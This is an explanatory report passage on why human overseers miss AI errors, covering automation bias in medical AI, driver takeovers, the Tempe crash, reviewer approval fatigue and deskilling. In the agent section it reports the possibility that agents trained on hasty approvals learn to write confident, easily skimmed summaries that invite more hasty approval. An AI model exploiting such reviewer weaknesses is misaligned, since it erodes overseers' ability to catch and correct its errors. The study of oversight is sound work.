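A higher threshold is a mistake if missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm. In the example with 1% prevalence, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 avoids 60 false alarms per 1,000 patients but misses 2.4 more cancers. The change therefore does more harm than good if a missed cancer is more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm.

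Readers may also stop searching sooner. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who almost always answer "nothing there" can get into the habit of giving that answer quickly, before they have finished looking.

For a person monitoring an AI system, the rare targets are the machine's errors. The murmur detector described at the start cleared 718 patients, of whom six (0.8%) had a murmur. A physician who listens to these patients again will find about four of the six murmurs if the miss rate is 31%, and five or six if it is 7%. Improving the detector makes its remaining errors rarer and can further lower the share the physician catches, although the total number of missed murmurs will usually fall.

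### A detector that stopped working

In an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, 48 participants each classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten, with advice from what they believed was a working AI. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

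Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. From the second block onwards, participants did better than the AI but worse than physicians who had not yet seen its advice. When asked afterwards to describe the experiment, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether anything had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed it.

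These participants got no feedback on whether they were right, so disagreement with the AI was their main clue. Suppose a physician judges 80% of recordings correctly, independently of the AI. The physician would disagree with the AI on 26% of recordings when it is 90% reliable and on 80% when it is always wrong, a difference that should be easy to notice. But if the AI's reliability falls only from 90% to 80%, disagreement rises from 26% to 32%, which is too small a change to notice in a few dozen cases.

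The physicians may also have blamed themselves for the disagreements. Half of them gave an answer before they saw the AI's. Their confidence in these first answers fell over the session, although their accuracy did not. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to doubt their own ears instead of the AI.

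One limit of the experiment is that 37.5% of participants were final-year medical students, although experience did not affect the results. The AI also went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 recordings, whereas a real fault may develop more slowly or come and go. A slow fault would be harder to notice in one session, but staff would have weeks to compare notes. The last block also had mismatched pictures, so it is impossible to tell how much of the final drop came from the wrong advice alone.

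### Errors in fluent text

Language models give doctors a whole line of reasoning to accept or reject. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond when that reasoning is wrong. They randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For one group, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

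That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. These averages include three cases with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't measure whether it helped, as Sánchez points out, but it clearly did not fully protect them from the errors.

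A reviewer may also miss errors in machine-written text without knowing that a machine wrote it. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), Small, Austrian and colleagues had junior doctors at NYU Langone edit two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one written by a language model and one by the patient's own physicians. The junior doctors had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary, and did not know who had written it. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'.

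Part of this difference is reasonable, since the model's accounts left out less. The junior doctors added an average of 197 characters to them and 359 to the physicians' accounts, while deleting about the same amount from both. But when senior physicians compared the edited versions in 200 blind evaluations, they judged the human account to be freer of false statements in 52 and the model's in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129, and most of the differences they saw were slight. The editors didn't know which texts came from a machine, so trust in machines can't explain why more errors survived in the model's accounts. The editors may have checked well-organised drafts less, or the model's accounts may have started with more errors than they could fix in three minutes.

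The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not process a whole record at once, so it had to summarise its own summaries and often got the order of events wrong. Newer models can process more at once and don't need this step.

### Making people judge first

If a suggestion works as an anchor, people might resist it better by reaching their own answer first. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues tested it by having half of their participants classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, then letting them change their minds. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

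Judging recordings before seeing the AI's answer did not improve physicians' accuracy. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who judged first gave correct final answers for 52.1% of recordings, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who judged first were no less accurate than before, so they must have changed correct answers to incorrect ones after seeing the AI's. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings per block, the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

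However, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research at the university in which people who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. Physicians did too, especially when a language model explained the recommendation. The order may matter more when the AI presents an argument than when it gives a one-word answer like "abnormal".

Even if asking the physician for a first answer doesn't improve the final one, it also leaves a record of how often the physician and the machine disagree before either influences the other. An engineer could use that record to detect a fault that the physician has missed. But giving a first answer takes time, so hospitals may be reluctant to require it for every case.

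### Warnings, explanations and practice

A warning that directs attention to doubtful cases has done better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The traffic light showed the average rating that three language models from different families gave the recommendation. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

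The result is promising, but the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light also works only if the other models detect the error. They may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they might make themselves. If they all make the same mistake, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than seeing no light.

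Dratsch suggested a simpler display that shows the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America, but his experiment did not test one. Such a display might help, because the doctors in the study by Gaube and colleagues felt less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, and seeing a low probability might persuade them to act on that doubt. It would not help when the system assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, and could then strengthen the anchoring effect.

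Explanations are a less promising way to help people notice machine errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading answer from a language model often failed to improve on their first diagnosis or did worse. Letting them read the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect, although the study's estimates are very uncertain. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so they can be persuasive without showing how the model reached its answer.

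A link to the evidence is more useful than an argument for the conclusion. Becker's Hospital Review reports that NYU Langone, after its test, linked every fact in its AI summaries to its source note. A physician can then check a suspicious statement in seconds, but still has to decide which statements to check.

Practice with known errors might counter the effect of rarity. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This probably lowered people's threshold for reporting a target, because false alarms increased as well.

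*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting trials with known targets and immediate feedback also reduced misses when people searched for a letter T among Ls. When people looked for two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind had appeared in the inserted trials. Eye tracking suggested that the trials had taught people which features to look for, without making them search longer or report targets more readily. A hospital that plants missed murmurs to keep its physicians alert should therefore not expect them to become better at noticing other faults. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

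### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion when the advice comes from a machine. The false override rate is the share of a system's correct outputs that the monitor wrongly changes. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants 81% of the time. Their false override rate was therefore between about 10%, if they accepted every wrong answer, and about 21%, if they corrected every one. In the mammography experiment, when the suggestion was right, radiologists still gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time.

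People who trust their own judgement will sometimes wrongly overrule any adviser, so these figures don't show that people dislike machines. The comparison by Gaube and colleagues is a better test because only the stated source of the advice differed. Radiologists rated the same advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it just as often. The other doctors showed no clear difference in either respect. A doctor's stated distrust of AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they will catch its errors.

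Surveys of how people respond to AI are hard to interpret because people may not act as they say they would. Mahdavi, White and colleagues, in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 UK heart specialists what they would do if an AI contradicted their diagnosis. Most said they would keep to their own judgement and look for further evidence, such as another test or a second opinion. On average, they wanted to be 65% to 69% sure of their own diagnosis before disregarding the AI, and those with more confidence in AI wanted to be surer. Another test is a good way to settle a disagreement, but nobody observed whether these specialists order one when they are busy.

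Rejecting advice is reasonable when most of it is wrong. Only 12% of alerts from Epic's original sepsis model were correct at Michigan, so a nurse who ignored every alert would have been right 88% of the time, but would also have ignored the alerts for patients who had sepsis. Urging staff to be more sceptical of machines in general would lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones. To reduce both errors, they need better evidence about which outputs are wrong.

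### Which failures a reviewer can see

The evidence available to a reviewer, and the time needed to check it, vary greatly with the kind of failure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. A marked spot on a scan is easy to inspect, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis can take as much thought as making one.

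People can catch many machine errors when they have the evidence at hand. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

| Failure | What the reviewer sees in a single case | Chance of noticing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar image or scene | Something visibly odd | Good, if there is time to act |
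| False alarm | A marked area that looks normal | Fair, and better with experience |
| Invented statement in a summary | A plausible sentence | Good with the record open, poor without it |
| Omission from a summary | A text that looks complete | Poor, unless the reviewer knows the patient |
| Missed disease | A clean result like most others | Poor, especially if disease is rare |
| Change in prevalence | The same kind of alarm as before | None from one case, good over many if the true diagnoses come back |
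| Errors concentrated in one group | A plausible result | None from one case |
| Confident error that the system does not refer | Nothing, because the case never arrives | None |

The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements of how often reviewers catch errors. Warnings, practice and more time can help a reviewer find an invented drug or a missed tumour, because the evidence is in the record or the image. But they can't help a reviewer tell from one patient's result that a model misses more disease in women than in men.

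## Taking over from a failing system: time, workload and lost skill

A person who notices an error still has to correct it. A physician can usually take a few minutes to listen to a heart again, but a safety driver may have only a second or two to steer. Both also have to do well at a task the machine has been doing for them, perhaps for months.

### The ironies of automation

The classic account of this problem predates modern machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft, points out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore watches on ordinary days and takes over on the worst ones, with less and less preparation:

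- **Manual skill fades without use.** An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for years may be a novice again, and may not be able to tell whether a swinging dial means a fault in the plant or their own clumsy control.
- **Knowledge fades too.** People recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.
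- **The operator lacks a current picture of the plant.** Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation. Automation can also hide a developing fault. For example, a controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings steady until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Her paper explains why operators' skill and awareness can be expected to decline, but it gives few measurements and so doesn't show how quickly.

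### How long a takeover takes

A person who takes over has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The takeover works only if these four steps together take less time than the warning allows.

In driving simulators, the first step is easy because the car sounds an alarm. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those with another task, during which the car would travel about 190 metres. The slowest driver took almost 26 seconds.

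Drivers respond faster in an emergency, but they can be holding the wheel before they have control of the car. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed roughly 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control. A failing system may also give no alarm, leaving the driver to detect the problem unaided.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's experimental software, with one safety driver at the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified Herzberg as the car approached at about 44 mph:

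| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Not moving, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
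| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go partly from where it had been. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never identified that Herzberg was crossing the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds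 before impact.

The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as the software allowed, and the brakes had taken hold at once, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph instead of 39. Volvo's emergency braking might have done better, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

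The safety driver looked down towards the bottom of the centre console six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, so she had long experience of uneventful trips. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had taken control within three seconds of an alert that the system was disengaging. If she had responded as quickly to the final alert, she would have been almost three seconds too late.

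The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It gave the probable cause as the Uber driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed three contributing causes, which it traced to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Other factors it cited were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

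The driver's inattention was serious, but Uber had relied almost entirely on her to prevent a crash. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Afterward, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and to brake hard even when it couldn't prevent a collision. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

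### Drivers and remote assistants

Driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars rely on the driver to watch the road continuously and intervene. NHTSA, the US car-safety regulator, reported in 2024 on crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most attentive drivers could respond in that time, so inattention is a more likely explanation for these crashes than lack of time. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to drivers. Crashes continued, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had gone far enough.

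Driverless taxis instead use remote assistants, who respond to the car's requests for help while the software keeps control. If the car can wait safely, the assistant has far more time than a driver would have in an emergency. But the assistant still has to judge the scene correctly from a distance, and Waymo's assistant did not do so in the Austin school-bus case.

Remote assistance can also fail when many cars need it at once. Suppose one assistant covers 40 cars, each car requests help once every five hours, and each request takes two minutes to handle. The assistant is busy for about 16 minutes an hour. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and all 40 cars request help within a few minutes, the last one will wait well over an hour. A company that staffs for the average workload will therefore have too few assistants in the kind of event that the software handles badly.

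### A minute to decide

More time does not help much if the person has no independent evidence. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. Its automation was conventional, meaning that engineers wrote the rules for classifying a target. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

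According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They received no working identification signal from the jet and had limited communications with other units. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. In April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

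A minute is about ten times as long as the drivers in the simulator typically needed. But looking at the same screen for longer would not have shown the crew that the classification was wrong. They needed a second source of information, such as the missing identification signal, before the target appeared.

### A hundred approvals an hour

A reviewer can also run out of time when no single decision is urgent. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Many ask a person for permission before they act. If agents send one reviewer 100 requests an hour, the reviewer has 36 seconds for each, with no breaks. If ten requests need three minutes each, the other 90 get 20 seconds each.

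Requests also don't arrive evenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = (λ / μ) / (μ − λ)

where *λ* is the number of requests per hour and *μ* is the number that the reviewer could handle per hour. A reviewer who spends an average of 30 seconds on each request can handle 120 an hour, so with 100 arriving, the average wait is 2.5 minutes. If the reviewer spends 34 seconds instead, the wait rises to nearly ten minutes. Four seconds of extra care per request almost quadruples the delay, so anyone waiting for the agent to finish has a strong reason to want faster approvals.

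Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They point out that the reviewer is often also the user who wants the task done. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers use approvals to train agents, hasty approvals could teach the agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that encourage more hasty approvals.

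The paper's broader claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", but the evidence for this is incomplete. It is a position paper with no new experiment, and much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI to write or program, not people who review the AI's actions. It also groups fatigue, which a break can cure, with lasting loss of skill, which takes practice to restore. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility.

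The best remedy for overload is to send the reviewer fewer requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits within which an agent may act freely, having software check whatever needs no judgement, and grouping related actions into one review. Suppose software approves 80 routine requests an hour and passes the other 20 to the reviewer, who then has three minutes for each. If a hurried reviewer catches 40% of the harmful requests they see and an unhurried one catches 80%, this arrangement catches more harmful requests overall as long as the software passes on more than half of them. Somebody also has to check a sample of the requests the software approves.

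An organisation can also look for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. A few planted errors, which the reviewer learns about soon afterwards, would probably damage trust less than frequent artificial failures.

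### Do doctors lose skill?

The most direct evidence of skill loss from AI in medicine comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of each procedure determined whether the AI was on.

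The researchers compared examinations in the three months before AI was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors averaged about 28 years' experience, so a drop this large within months would be striking.

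Other changes at the centres could also explain it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Busier doctors may also have spent less time on each patient. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

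In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become worse at finding them, with the AI making up for only part of the loss. The study had no comparison centres without AI, so it can't show which explanation is right. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, did not change.

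Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require laboratory confirmation.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
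|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's odds of finding a polyp changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in those odds, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All seven were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

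Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. A hospital whose AI suddenly fails could still face such a loss, because its doctors would be in much the same position as the Polish ones. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls this a reassuring signal, although three years of ordinary learning could have offset a loss.

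Sánchez searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study, which its researchers describe as a way to generate hypotheses. Skill loss in colonoscopy is therefore a reasonable concern, but it has not yet been established. These studies also provide little evidence about doctors who never learned to work without AI.

### Practice, manual work and a safe stop

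Bainbridge argued that the right response depends on how quickly a failure does harm. If it does harm within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the harm would be unacceptable, they should not build the system. If there is slightly more time, operators can use responses they have rehearsed enough to carry out with little thought. A person can diagnose the problem and shut the process down by hand only if the process can safely be left for several minutes. By this standard, Uber should not have relied on a driver for an emergency that its software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact.

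Rehearsal works best for failures that trainers can foresee. Training fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic simulator, while a simple one can teach how a process behaves. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommends practice in general problem-solving as well as in fixed procedures. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

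Regular manual work keeps skills in use, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of it in every shift. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study with the same title, recommends scheduled practice with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulation. It also recommends that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, which would reveal a loss of skill before an emergency did.

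If the AI works, turning it off so that doctors can practise means missing some adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that holds in routine use, turning the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 patients would leave about eight more patients with undetected adenomas. If the practice prevented a six-point drop in doctors' unaided detection rate, and the AI was out of service for 1% of patients, it would help fewer than one patient per 1,000 during outages. Simulation is therefore the better choice if the only aim is to prepare for outages. Practising on patients is easier to justify if it also helps doctors find what the AI misses when it is working, or if the AI adds little in routine use, as several studies outside controlled trials have found.

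A safe automatic stop avoids the need for a rapid takeover. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, a car that signals its driver to take over must generally keep driving for at least ten seconds, then stop if the driver does not respond. Ten seconds is longer than most drivers in the simulator needed, and the automatic stop is there for slower drivers. But stopping is not safe everywhere, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. The software also has to detect its own failure, which Waymo's did not do when its cars drove past school buses.

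Stopping an AI agent is often easy. The system can treat unreviewed requests as refused, so a backlog causes delay instead of unchecked actions. Stopping halfway through a task can still do damage, for example by leaving a database partly updated, so the agent needs a way to undo its work. Switching off the murmur detector leaves the clinic dependent on physicians who can still recognise a murmur through a stethoscope.

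## When adding a human makes the result better or worse

A physician who can still recognise a murmur can correct the detector when it is wrong, but may also overrule it when it is right. The physician's check improves the results only if it removes more errors than it adds.

### The condition for a yes-or-no task

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false override rate. When there are only two possible answers, changing a wrong answer makes it right, and changing a right answer makes it wrong. After review, the remaining errors are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

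final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without the reviewer, the error rate would be *e*, so the reviewer helps only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who catches half of them removes 25. But if the same reviewer wrongly changes 4% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 38 errors, and the error rate rises from 5% to 6.3%. If the reviewer wrongly changes only 1% of them, that adds fewer than ten errors, and the error rate falls to about 3.5% instead.

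A false override rate of 4% is high for this machine, because it produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, which gives the reviewer far more chances to spoil an answer than to fix one. The condition gets stricter as machines improve. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its errors must keep the false override rate below about 0.5%.

The condition also means that more than half of the reviewer's changes must be right. In the example with the 4% rate, only 25 of 63 were right. A hospital can check this by following up a sample of the changes, even if it doesn't know how many errors the reviewer missed.

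### When some errors do more harm than others

The formula counts all errors equally. If a machine error that slips through does *k* times as much harm as a needless override, the reviewer reduces total harm when

k × e × c > (1 − e) × f

With a machine error rate of 1%, a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 4%, the reviewer increases the number of errors but still reduces harm if *k* is more than about 8. If the machine error is a missed heart attack and the false override leads to an unnecessary blood test, *k* is probably far higher. Listening again to the patients cleared by the murmur detector finds about five murmurs and adds about 71 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if missing a murmur is more than about 15 times as bad as an unnecessary ultrasound.

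AI advice can reduce the number of errors a person makes but increase the harm those errors cause. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI support. With AI, their false alarms fell from 124 to 53, but the number of cancers they missed rose from 72 to 95. They missed 39 cancers they had found without AI, and found 16 they had missed without it. Total errors fell by about a quarter, but the change did more harm than good if a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. The balance would be different in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare and radiologists raise far fewer false alarms.

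### When the human and the machine make the same mistakes

Suppose the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and a radiologist working alone is wrong in 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases. But if the radiologist is also wrong in 60% of the cases the machine gets wrong, perhaps because both make more errors on dense breast tissue, both are wrong in 3% of cases. The two agree in those cases, so resolving every disagreement correctly would still leave an error rate of 3%.

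Real screening data show partly shared errors. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system with the first radiologist to read each scan in 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark. The researchers set the AI to have about the same specificity as the radiologists:

| | Cancers | Flagged by the first radiologist | Flagged by the AI |
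|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 1,476 | 1,252 | 1,156 |
| Found later, within two years | 557 | 39 | 117 |
| Total | 2,033 | 1,291 | 1,273 |

The AI and the radiologist flagged almost the same number of cancers, but not all the same ones. The AI flagged at least 78 of the later cancers that the radiologist had passed, and the radiologist flagged at least 96 of the screening cancers that the AI had passed. Together they could therefore find more than either alone. However, they missed at least 401 of the same cancers, compared with about 277 if their misses had been unrelated.

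Many of those 401 cancers were probably not visible when the women were screened. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites earlier research in which only 20% to 30% of cancers diagnosed between screenings had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The Danish comparison also favours the radiologists, because a cancer counted as "found at screening" only if radiologists had found it.

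People can also become too confident when they agree with a machine that used the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist's suspicion multiplies the odds by 4, and an AI alarm multiplies them by 9. If the two are based on separate evidence, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If both are based on the same shadow on the X-ray, the radiologist's suspicion adds little to the alarm, and the probability is closer to 50%.

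### Two standards of success

A hospital can compare a physician using AI with either the AI alone or a physician without AI. If the AI could safely and legally act alone, adding a physician should improve the results. If a physician has to make the decision anyway, the AI only needs to not make the physician's results worse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which the choice of standard matters. People did several tasks with help from an AI of the same accuracy:

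| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

AI help raised people's accuracy on hotel reviews by 14 percentage points, but the AI was more accurate on its own. A company that only compared its reviewers with and without AI would miss this. On the bird task, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. Together they cut the AI's error rate from 27% to 10%, so people must have caught at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

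### The average result across experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second analysis in *AutoAnalysis*. It covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost all of them new and all about generative AI.

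| Person with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, person or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so people were often overruling an AI that was better than they were.

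The kind of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), as most reviewers of medical AI do, and a gain when people had to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. In the 2024 analysis, showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference to either comparison. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations.

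"Whichever was better alone" is a demanding comparison, because a hospital may not know in advance whether its physicians or its software will do better on its own patients. The 2026 figure of −0.35 also comes from only 171 results, since most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern using different methods and studies.

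### Doctors with an AI more accurate than themselves

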